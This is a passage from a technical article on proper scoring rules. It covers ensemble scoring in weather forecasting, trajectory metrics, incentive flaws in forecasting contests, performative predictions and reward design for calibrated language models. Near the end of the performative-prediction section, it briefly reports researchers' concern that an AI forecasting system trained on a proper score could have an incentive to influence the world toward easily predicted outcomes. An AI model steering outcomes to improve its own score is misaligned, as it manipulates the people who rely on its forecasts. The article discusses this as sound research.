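| 5 | 0.69 | 0.677 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

With one member, the spread term vanishes and the score is the distance between a single draw and the outcome, which rewards complete collapse. With two members, complete collapse still scores better (0.798) than honest sampling (0.846). With three or more members, a forecaster gains only by collapsing the forecast partway, and with fifty the gain is about 0.0002 degrees.

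The CRPS is still strictly proper. It treats the ensemble as a distribution with probability 1/M on each member, and no such distribution equals N(0, 1). If the forecaster could choose the two values herself, she would do best with the 25% and 75% quantiles of her belief, about −0.67 and 0.67, which have an expected score of 0.636. Two random draws are usually worse placed than that, and narrowing the distribution they come from makes badly placed draws less common.

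### Fair scores

No scoring rule can make random sampling a forecaster's best policy, because she can always work out which M values have the lowest expected penalty under her beliefs and report those. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, therefore assumes that the members are random draws and considers which distribution they should come from. A score is fair if its average over both the draws and the outcome is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. According to *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024), Fricker and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013 under more restrictive assumptions.

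The Brier score shows what needs correcting. Suppose the chance of rain is 25% and the forecast is the share of members that predict rain. With one member, an honest draw has an expected Brier score of 3/8, while a member that always says "dry" has 1/4. Ferro calculates that the best probability of rain to draw from is 0 with two members, 17% with four and 21% with eight. The cause is sampling noise, which adds its variance to the expected score and is smallest when all the members agree. If p̂ is the share of members that predict rain, subtracting

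p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1)

removes the effect of the noise on average, and the best probability is then 25% for any ensemble of two or more.

Making this correction at every temperature threshold and integrating gives the fair CRPS:

(1/M) Σ_j |x_j − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k|.

The new divisor, M(M − 1), is the number of ordered pairs of different members, so the zero differences between each member and itself no longer lower the average. If the members are independent draws, the expected fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution they were drawn from, for any ensemble of two or more members. A single member has no pairs, and Ferro shows that the only fair scores for it are trivial.

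The correction often makes little difference when people compare existing systems. In Ferro's example of seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered the European centre's score from 51 to 49 mm per month and Météo-France's from 42 to 39, which left their order unchanged. It matters much more in training, because an optimiser moves the spread towards the value with the best expected score. With two members and the plain CRPS, that value is only 38% of the correct spread.

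There is still a case for the plain score. The scoringrules package uses it by default because, according to its documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*, people usually have to make decisions from the members they have, not from the unknown distribution behind them. A gardener with only two sampled temperatures is worse informed than one with fifty, and the plain score reflects that.

### The logarithmic score favours too much spread

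An ensemble has no density, so the logarithmic score needs an extra step. A common choice is to fit a normal distribution with the ensemble's sample mean m and sample variance v. Siegert, Ferro and colleagues (2019), in *The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions*, show that the score then favours ensembles with too much spread. ("Ignorance score" is another name for the logarithmic score.) If the temperature follows N(0, 1), their formulas imply that the best distribution to draw from has variance

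s² = (M − 1)/(M − 3).

The best standard deviation is therefore 1.41 with five members, 1.13 with ten and 1.02 with fifty. With fewer than four members, the expected score is infinite.

The sample variance of a small ensemble is sometimes far too small by chance, as in Gneiting and Raftery's pressure experiment, and the score divides the squared error by this variance. Drawing the members from a wider distribution makes such small variances less common. With five members, honest sampling has an expected score of 1.98, and drawing with s = 1.41 lowers it to 1.83. Scoring the full distribution N(0, 1) directly would give an expected score of 1.42.

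Siegert and colleagues correct the score by multiplying the squared-error term by (M − 3)/(M − 1) and subtracting a constant that depends only on M. The corrected score is fair if the members are independent draws from a normal distribution.

Without a correction, a large ensemble can also score better than a better-informed small one. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, examined forecasts of European summer temperatures. A large ensemble that only represented the climate's base rate could outrank a smaller one from a physical model under the uncorrected score, but the physical model ranked higher under the corrected score whatever the ensemble sizes.

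### The degeneracy of the fair CRPS

The fair CRPS has an odd property. Suppose all members but one equal the outcome, and the last is d degrees away. The average distance from the outcome is d/M. Of the pairs of different members, M − 1 are d degrees apart, and each appears twice in the double sum, so the credit for spread is

2(M − 1)d/(2M(M − 1)) = d/M.

The two terms cancel, and the score is zero however large d is.

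With two members, the fair CRPS is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them, or zero if the outcome falls inside. Unlike the interval score, it doesn't also penalize width. It is still fair, because two independent draws from an overly wide distribution often land far from the outcome on the same side.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, met this degeneracy when they built a machine-learned ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They were concerned that the low-precision arithmetic common in training would make it more likely to matter. Their "almost fair" CRPS is a weighted average,

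α × (fair CRPS) + (1 − α) × (plain CRPS),

with α = 0.95. A stray member now adds (1 − α)d/M² to the penalty. With two members, one that is 30 degrees off adds about 0.4 degrees, which is small but enough to give the optimiser a direction. The cost is a slight bias towards narrow ensembles. In the normal example, the best s is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four.

### Machine-learned weather ensembles

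Early machine-learned weather models produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, and code its strength as 1 in the town it hits and 0 in the other. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so 1 on average. A forecast of 0.5 in each town always has an error of 0.5. This blurred forecast has the lower average error, although it is not one of the possible outcomes.

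As a result, whole weather maps gradually lose detail. Lang and colleagues found that ECMWF's model trained on squared error showed less small-scale structure in its ten-day forecasts than in its one-day forecasts. They also note that ensembles of such models tend to have too little spread.

AIFS-CRPS instead feeds random noise into the network, so each run gives a different forecast. In training, the network produces two or four forecasts from the same starting point, which are scored against what happened using the almost fair CRPS. Lang and colleagues tested 50-member ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, the new forecasts scored 5–20% better, and individual members kept realistic detail throughout. The new forecasts were worse high in the atmosphere, where the loss function gave errors little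 weight.

Outside the tropics, the new ensemble had too much spread for several variables. Lang and colleagues think the likely cause is the starting conditions, which they took from the physics-based ensemble and which include perturbations added to increase its spread. In early tests, changing the size of these perturbations improved the match between spread and error. Their explanation is plausible because the almost fair score itself slightly favours less spread.

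Later models have used similar losses. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained *FourCastNet 3* with 16 members, and it also beat the ECMWF ensemble. They point out that summing the CRPS over locations scores each location separately, so shuffling the members independently at each location leaves every local score unchanged, even though the individual maps no longer look like weather. They therefore added a term that compares the forecast and observed patterns at different spatial scales.

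*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compared the almost fair CRPS with energy scores that treat many locations jointly. Skill was broadly similar on standard measures. In separate experiments, every loss that explicitly accounted for spatial scale made the forecast maps more realistic.

In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) used the fair CRPS with only two members, where the degeneracy is worst. His networks get their randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run. The 51-member ensemble beat ECMWF's on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time in 2022, and its spread was 0.99 times its error, where 1 is ideal. Training took less than three days on one graphics processor. The degeneracy therefore doesn't prevent good results, at least when the networks first learn to make single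 forecasts, as these did.

### When members depend on one another

The fair CRPS assumes that the members are independent draws once the starting conditions are fixed. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows how badly it can fail when they aren't. He studies post-processing, where a statistical model adjusts an existing ensemble to remove its errors. In his simplest example, the adjustment uses the ensemble mean:

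new member = b × (ensemble mean) + c × (old member − ensemble mean).

The original forecasts are already reliable, so b and c should both be 1. But with three members, the expected fair CRPS is lowest when b = 0.75 and c = 2.37. These values improve the fair CRPS from 0.564 to 0.446, but they make the spread 2.45 times as large as it should be for the error of the ensemble mean. With ten members, this ratio is 1.24. Minimising the plain CRPS keeps the ratio at 1 but makes the members vary too little from one occasion to the next. Their total variance is 69% of the observed variance with three members and 90% with ten.

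With two members, for example, the adjusted members always lie on opposite sides of a shared centre, so raising c moves both away from it and the outcome falls between them more often. Since the fair CRPS of two members doesn't penalise width, the expected score keeps improving as c grows, and no finite c is best. Independent draws can't improve the score this way, because the position of one doesn't depend on the position of the other.

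Neural networks can learn to exploit the score in the same way. Roberts tested a transformer that adjusts each member after comparing it with the others, using ECMWF forecasts of weekly temperatures up to six weeks ahead. When he trained it on nine members, the spread was about 20% larger than the error. With three, the spread was 2.8 times the error. Spread and error were then both about ten times as large as in the original forecasts, yet the fair CRPS was much lower. Testing nine-member forecasts on new data didn't reveal the problem either. After Roberts removed average biases, the network trained on nine members seemed to improve these forecasts for weeks two to six, but it made 100-member forecasts worse than the originals.

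His remedy is a transformer that processes each member separately and compares different weeks of the same forecast rather than different members. Training on three or nine members gave nearly the same results, and the benefits were the same for ensembles of 9 and 100. The benefits came mostly from correcting average biases, and the first week's forecasts were slightly worse once he had removed those biases.

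Ferro had already proved that fair scores exist only for some kinds of dependence. For yes-or-no events, he gives a fair score for members with a known, constant correlation, but estimating that correlation from the same ensemble makes the score unfair. It seems safer to keep the members independent, as AIFS-CRPS and Sonny-ENS do by giving each run its own random noise. Comparing spread with error is also a useful check, since it revealed the fault when the fair CRPS did not.

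### Best-of-K error

Self-driving cars need forecasts of where other road users will go. Researchers often let a model propose K possible paths and score only the one that ends closest to the true position:

min over k of ‖x_k − y‖.

The other K − 1 paths don't affect the score, however bad they are. If the paths are random draws from a forecast, this changes which forecast scores best.

Suppose a car at a junction goes straight on with probability 90% and turns left with probability 10%, and a forecaster gets a penalty of 1 if none of her K guesses has the right direction. If she draws "left" with probability p, her expected penalty is

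0.1(1 − p)^K + 0.9p^K.

With K = 1 the penalty is the absolute error, and she should always guess "straight on". With K = 2 it is the Brier score, and p = 10% is best. With K = 6 she does best to draw "left" 39% of the time, which lowers her expected penalty to 0.008, from 0.053 at p = 10%. Brehmer and Gneiting's family S_α uses the same formula, with K as the exponent, so a K above 2 rewards a forecast vaguer than her belief.

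For a continuous quantity the reward for spreading starts later. If the outcome follows N(0, 1) and she takes two draws from N(0, s²), the best s is about 0.55. As K grows, Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, show that the best density approaches the square root of the true one, rescaled to a total probability of 1. For N(0, 1) this is N(0, 2). The distance from an outcome at x to the nearest of K draws is roughly proportional to 1/(K p(x)), where p is the density she draws from. If the true density is q, she therefore wants to minimise

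∫ q(x)/p(x) dx,

and the best p is proportional to √q. An extra draw helps little where there are many already, so it pays to move some to unlikely places.

Their proof covers only one dimension. In two dimensions, such as positions on a map, the distance to the nearest draw shrinks only as 1/√K. The same calculation then gives a density proportional to q^(2/3) for very large K, which is less spread out than √q but still too wide. Their results on real motorway traffic, with 100 draws in training, were closer to the square root. Squaring the learned densities and rescaling them worked best as a correction. Corrections of this kind improved the logarithmic score from 5.48 to 5.28 at the first time step and from 5.50 to 5.12 at the third. For pedestrians, a similar correction helped at the first two time steps but not later.

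Best-of-K error also falls as K rises, even if the model hasn't improved. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that a model can reach deceptively low errors just by producing more samples. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting a log-likelihood as well. *AeroCast* (2026), which predicts the paths of flying obstacles, reports a log-likelihood and the CRPS alongside its best-of-five errors.

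Many current models compute their K paths instead of drawing them at random. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes how two popular driving benchmarks, both usually with K = 6, reward different sets of paths from these models. Best-of-K distance tolerates several similar paths near the most likely destination. Other measures record only whether some path ended within a set window around the true position, and these reward spreading the paths further apart. So best-of-K error favours more spread than honest sampling gives, but less than the window measures favour.

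Knoche and colleagues propose training a model on the logarithmic score and then computing the six paths with the best expected score on each measure. In effect, they find the Bayes act for each measure from one predictive distribution. Their model achieved the best results so far on every measure of the Waymo motion prediction benchmark. The computed paths are only as good as the distribution they come from. When the researchers applied the same method to an existing model, QCNet, the distance measures showed that its distribution was wrong.

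## Where a strictly proper score does not secure honest forecasts

A strictly proper score makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about nothing but her own expected score, every forecast counts with a weight fixed in advance, and her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Real forecasting arrangements often break one of these conditions, and she can then gain by misreporting.

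### Winner-take-all contests

Suppose two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 70%, and a prize goes to whoever has the better Brier score, with ties settled by a coin toss. If both report 70%, each wins half the time. If one reports 71% instead, she wins whenever it rains, so her probability of winning rises to 0.7. Her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, and this doesn't matter to her because the prize depends only on the ranking. The other forecaster can respond with 72%, and this continues until both have collapsed their forecasts to 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less than 100%, because the lower report wins only if it stays dry.

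Competing to outscore a rival can also reward exaggeration when the forecasters' beliefs differ. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and whose rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. They credit the theory to Lichtendahl and Winkler, who in 2007 modelled two forecasters who each wanted both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. In that model, forecasters who cared about rank typically wanted to report more extreme probabilities than they believed.

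Some contestants act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which earned prizes.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) describes the belief that skill wins out in contests with many questions as folklore that has helped keep winner-take-all contests popular. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, tested this belief by simulation. In a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three, a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 less accurate rivals. She won a prize 13.5% of the time if she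 was honest, and 17.3% if she distorted two of her forecasts in the best way they found. (Picking the best of many simulated distortions slightly exaggerates the gain.) After about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

More questions didn't remove the problem entirely. In another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while forecasters whose forecasts were slightly off-centre managed about 15%. Their scores were worse on average but varied more, so they more often got the unusually good score needed to finish near the top of a large field. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, similarly points out that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than people expect to be one of the best forecasters.

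Exaggeration doesn't always harm the organiser. In a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues, who cite the model, reply that other ways of combining forecasts do better than simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty the only best policy for every forecaster. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a fixed rule can produce only finitely many results, so some misreport must do as well as the truth.

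They therefore use a lottery, which they call ELF. With n forecasters and a strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (average penalty of the others − her own penalty).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. She can't change the others' penalties, so she has the best chance of winning when she minimizes her own expected penalty by reporting honestly. In the rain example, an honest report gives her a 50% chance against an honest rival, and claiming certainty lowers it to 45.5%. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all scores instead would distort incentives, as skill scores do, because the divisor depends on the outcome.

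When there are several events, ELF averages these probabilities. The most accurate forecaster always has the best chance of winning, but the formula caps that chance at 2/n for n entrants, which is 2% with 100. Witkowski and colleagues' second design, I-ELF, runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Honest forecasting is still the single best strategy if forecasters also believe the events are independent.

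That guarantee can require a very large number of events to matter. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 80%. Comparing their total Brier scores picks the better forecaster with 95% probability after about 230 events. I-ELF takes about 27,000 events to do the same, because each lottery adds far more noise than the event's outcome does. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a weaker requirement, approximate truthfulness, under which a strategic forecaster's reports stay within a set distance of her beliefs.

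A lottery also doesn't help if forecasters care more about their rank than about the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to offer more money.

### Risk attitudes and nonlinear prizes

A forecaster with no rivals may still misreport if the value she puts on money isn't proportional to the amount. Suppose a scorer pays her 1 − (p − y)² in units of $100, and this is all the money she has. If she values money by its square root, each extra dollar matters less to her the more she receives. When she believes the chance of rain is 70%, an honest report pays her $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't. Her best report is about 65%, which narrows the gap between the two payments. If she is risk-seeking and values money by its square, her best report is 100%. Both effects shrink if the payments are small compared with her wealth.

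The remedy is to reward her with a chance of winning a fixed prize. If she wins with probability 1 − (p − y)², her expected satisfaction rises in proportion to her chance of winning, however she feels about risk. Witkowski and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used lotteries this way, and their own contests have the same benefit. This method depends on the prize being worth the same to her whatever the outcome. A gardener who believes the chance of frost is 10%, but would value the prize twice as much after a frost had killed her plants, does best to report 18%.

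MacKay concludes that a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to her score, because a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. Metaculus nevertheless divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, with nothing for anyone whose total is negative. The Peer score is 100 times the amount by which a forecaster's logarithmic score beats the average of everyone else's.

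Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the total itself would have spread the money too thinly. Applied to past tournaments, squaring the total gave the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average, compared with 41% under the previous system.

Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That is reasonable for a forecaster who is well ahead, but not for one whose total is near zero. Suppose one question remains, and a forecaster agrees with everyone else that the probability is 70%. If her total is 600, an honest report maximizes the expected square of her final total. If her total is 0, an honest report earns her nothing, and her best report is 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus allows. She then gains 120 points if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, her total falls below zero, but she had no prize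 to lose. Peer scores add up to zero across forecasters, so a tournament may have many people in this position.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

A proper score stops being proper if the scorer weights it by the outcome, as with the Brier score that counted frosty nights more heavily. The forecaster then does best to report her believed density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to total 1, because her expected penalty is proportional to the ordinary expected score of someone who believes the reweighted density. Scoring only the days with floods is an extreme case, where the weight is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. She then does best to forecast a flood with certainty every day, even if she thinks the chance is 1%.

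News coverage works much like this, since few people check a forecast unless something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the manslaughter convictions of Italian scientists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

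Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. For each outcome, the simulation draws μ from N(0, ⅓) and then draws the outcome from N(μ, ⅔). The perfect forecaster knows μ and gives it as her point forecast. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts 0. The "extremist" knows μ but forecasts μ + 2.5. The table gives their mean absolute errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
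|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, mostly because of chance, since μ averages only 0.69 on those occasions. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem, because the perfect forecaster is right on average when she predicts high values.

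A scorer who cares about extremes can keep the score proper by putting the weight on thresholds:

∫ w(x) (P(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the CRPS with extra weight on some outcomes, such as river levels above the flood mark. Each threshold contributes a Brier score, and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so the weighted sum is proper. It is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Calm days count too, because a forecaster who always predicts a flood gets a penalty at the high thresholds whenever the river stays low. Like the CRPS, this score is weak at detecting wrong tails.

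If a scorer uses the logarithmic score only on flood days and then makes it proper by Brehmer and Gneiting's method, the result is the conditional likelihood score. This score assesses the forecast's shape above the flood mark but not the probability of a flood, so a forecaster who gives a flood a 1% chance can score the same as one who gives it a 50% chance. The censored likelihood score assesses that probability too. On a flood day the penalty is −ln p(y), and on any other day it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability that there would be no flood.

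Researchers disagree about whether these weighted scores are worth using. Lerch and colleagues doubted that they detect the better of two forecasts more reliably than unweighted scores do. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in reply that they help when a user cares about only one region of outcomes, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. That seems right for someone who uses river forecasts only to plan for floods. Allen's *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) provides software for computing the scores. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed one.

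### Choosing questions on forecasting platforms

On many platforms, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and this affects their average scores even if every forecast is honest. Sempere and Lawsen show that to protect an average Brier score of p(1 − p), a forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.16, she should skip anything between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever happened, because its penalty would be above 0.16. The questions she skips may be the ones on which people most need help.

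Scoring each forecaster relative to the others reduces this problem but rewards copying the crowd. Suppose a forecaster's score on each question is her Brier score minus the average of the others' Brier scores, and the platform adds these up. If two other people say 60% and 80%, she can copy their average of 70%. Her penalty is then 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while theirs average 0.10 and 0.50. She beats their average by 0.01 either way without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen argue that such copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying.

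Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about posting fewer comments over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better not to share. A forecaster can also raise her main account's relative score by opening extra accounts and filling them with bad forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding groups for their joint score, so that members gain by sharing.

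### Questions that close early

The most serious flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found concerned timing. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days until the question was resolved. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within a year. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that he resigns at the end of the second week, and that he will otherwise stay all year. If she says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards, her expected score is

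0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

The first two weeks make up her whole score if he resigns, but only 2/52 of it if he stays. This is outcome weighting again, and her best report is 74%. The distortion can be larger still. With a 1% chance of a resignation on the first day of a two-year question, she should say 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this case, but that comes from a slip in applying their formula.)

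The flaw might also have affected research. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% and found this improved its scores. Sempere and Lawsen show that the early-closing rule can reward this even when the original probabilities were correct, though they guess the effect was small. Good Judgment told them that it had pointed out the problem during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it.

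The remedy is to divide by the question's scheduled length, which nobody can change afterwards. Both terms in the formula then have the factor 2/52, so the best report is 10%. Metaculus does this by setting scores to zero between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Forecasters sometimes complain that they get few points for being right early, but this rule keeps the score proper. Another platform, CSET-Foretell (later the RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed), used the flawed rule.

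Even a corrected rule can't make people care about scores that arrive years later. One leading Foretell forecaster wrote that he would get a lot of points if a question resolved positively, but that a negative resolution was probably five years away and he wouldn't care by then.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In his 1956 paper, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks her can influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Public forecasts often violate this assumption. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and alarmed readers withdraw their money. If the forecaster says p, the chance of a run becomes

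f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p.

The only honest report is 70%, because f(0.7) = 0.7. It has an expected Brier score of 0.21. For other reports, the expected score is

p² − 2p f(p) + f(p) = 0.35 − 0.2p,

which keeps falling until p reaches 1. She does best by announcing that a run is certain. The true chance is then 85%, and her expected score is 0.15.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness. For any honest report that gives every outcome some probability, they can construct a case in which it is the only honest report but another report scores better, even when the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. They also show that, under mild conditions on how outcomes respond, such an honest report almost never scores best.

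The entropy curve H shows why. For a yes-or-no event, her expected penalty is H(p) + (f(p) − p)H′(p), and its slope with respect to p is

(f(p) − p)H″(p) + f′(p)H′(p).

At an honest report the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. It vanishes only if her report has no influence at that point or the entropy curve is flat there, which for the Brier score means at 50%. Otherwise she can gain by pushing the outcome towards whatever is easier to predict. Setting the slope to zero gives the error in her best report, provided that report is strictly between 0 and 1:

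p − f(p) = f′(p)H′(p)/H″(p).

For the Brier score, the gap p − f(p) between the forecaster's best report and the true chance it produces is f′(p)(p − ½). If the bank's depositors respond less strongly, so that f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the honest report is still 70%, but her best report is 77%, which makes the true chance 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors above 5–10% in simulations with the quadratic score.

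For two outcomes, a suitable score can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence is bounded. The formula gives a small error when the curve's slope is small compared with its curvature. But such a score soon becomes impractical as the allowed error shrinks. To keep the error within one percentage point when f′ can be as large as 1, with the curve's peak at 50%, the slope at 90% must be more than ten trillion times the slope at 60%. With more than two outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small.

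Another approach is to make the forecaster treat the chances as fixed. Suppose she announces 100% and runs then happen 85% of the time. If she reports 85% next time, and keeps reporting the frequency she last observed, her reports approach 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures, and prediction markets, lead to honest or nearly honest reports. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation.

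A forecaster may still be able to choose among honest forecasts that lead to very different outcomes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each makes the true chance of a run equal to the one reported. The depositors would surely prefer 10%. But the forecaster's best report under the Brier score is a 100% chance of a run, which is not honest because it makes the true chance about 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned about proposals to build powerful AI systems that only make forecasts, since a system trained on such a score could have a reason to influence the world.

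Forecasts also change outcomes when people use them to choose an action. Suppose a gardener's plants have a 60% chance of surviving if she covers them and a 5% chance if she doesn't. She asks a forecaster for both probabilities and picks the option with the higher one, and only the forecast for that option gets a score. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 0% for covering and 5% for not covering expects 0.0475, because the gardener leaves the plants uncovered and the false 0% is never tested.

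*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that a decision-maker can't reliably choose the best action using such forecasts. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that she can get accurate forecasts if she sometimes picks each action at random, but the gardener would then have to leave her plants uncovered on some cold nights. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several forecasters compete, with each one's gain equal to the others' loss. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the gardener towards an easily predicted outcome, because rival forecasters can predict it just as easily.

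## Scoring rules as training rewards for language models

Developers train machine-learned weather models by following the slope of the CRPS directly, but they often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Higher rewards are better, so a penalty enters the reward with a minus sign.

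### Rewarding correct answers

Suppose a model gives answer a with probability p_a, and that answer has probability q_a of being correct. Its expected reward is

Σ p_a q_a.

This is an average over draws, like the improper scores that reward a collapsed forecast. It is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer.

For example, suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and answer B has a 30% chance. As with absolute error in the rain example, putting all the probability on the likelier answer earns more on average than matching the true chances. A model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.58, while one that always gives A has an expected reward of 0.70.

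*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training can leave a model with much of its probability on a single output. This is not a problem if users only want the best answer, since always giving the answer most likely to be correct maximizes accuracy. But the model's probability for that answer then no longer indicates how likely it is to be correct.

### The c − p reward

A small change to the reward fixes this. Let c be 1 if the sampled answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability the model gave that answer. The new reward is c − p, and training treats p in the reward as a constant. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to an open-source model by Anthony Maio.

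The basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the sampled answer's probability. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the average update is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ ln p_a

= Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a

= −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The second line follows because ∇ ln p_a equals ∇p_a/p_a. The last sum is Brier's original score, so the average update is half the negative gradient of a strictly proper score.

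In the example, suppose the model currently gives A 90%. The average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for B, so training moves probability from A to B. At 70%, both average rewards are zero, so the movement stops. The p in the reward must be held fixed for this to work. If training instead maximised the expected reward Σ p_a(q_a − p_a) with every p free to vary, it would settle on 60% for A.

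Antunes and colleagues recommend such rewards only when the trainer sees just the result of the chosen action. For example, a legal office that sends a document to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. If the correct answer is known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

### Confidence stated in words

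Calculating the c − p reward requires the model's probability for each answer. This is easy to obtain when a model picks from a short list, but many models reason at length before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the final words is close to 100% even when the answer is wrong. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

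The correctness reward ignores a model's stated confidence, which is a separate output from its answer. The linearity argument therefore explains why the model's answers become concentrated, but not why its stated confidence would be high. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the correctness reward does nothing to lower the confidence of a wrong answer.

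Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term for the stated confidence r:

reward = c − (r − c)².

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%.

One might worry that a model could do well by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which earn exactly 0. But if an answer has probability q of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

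q − q(1 − q) = q².

This rises with q, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true chance of being correct.

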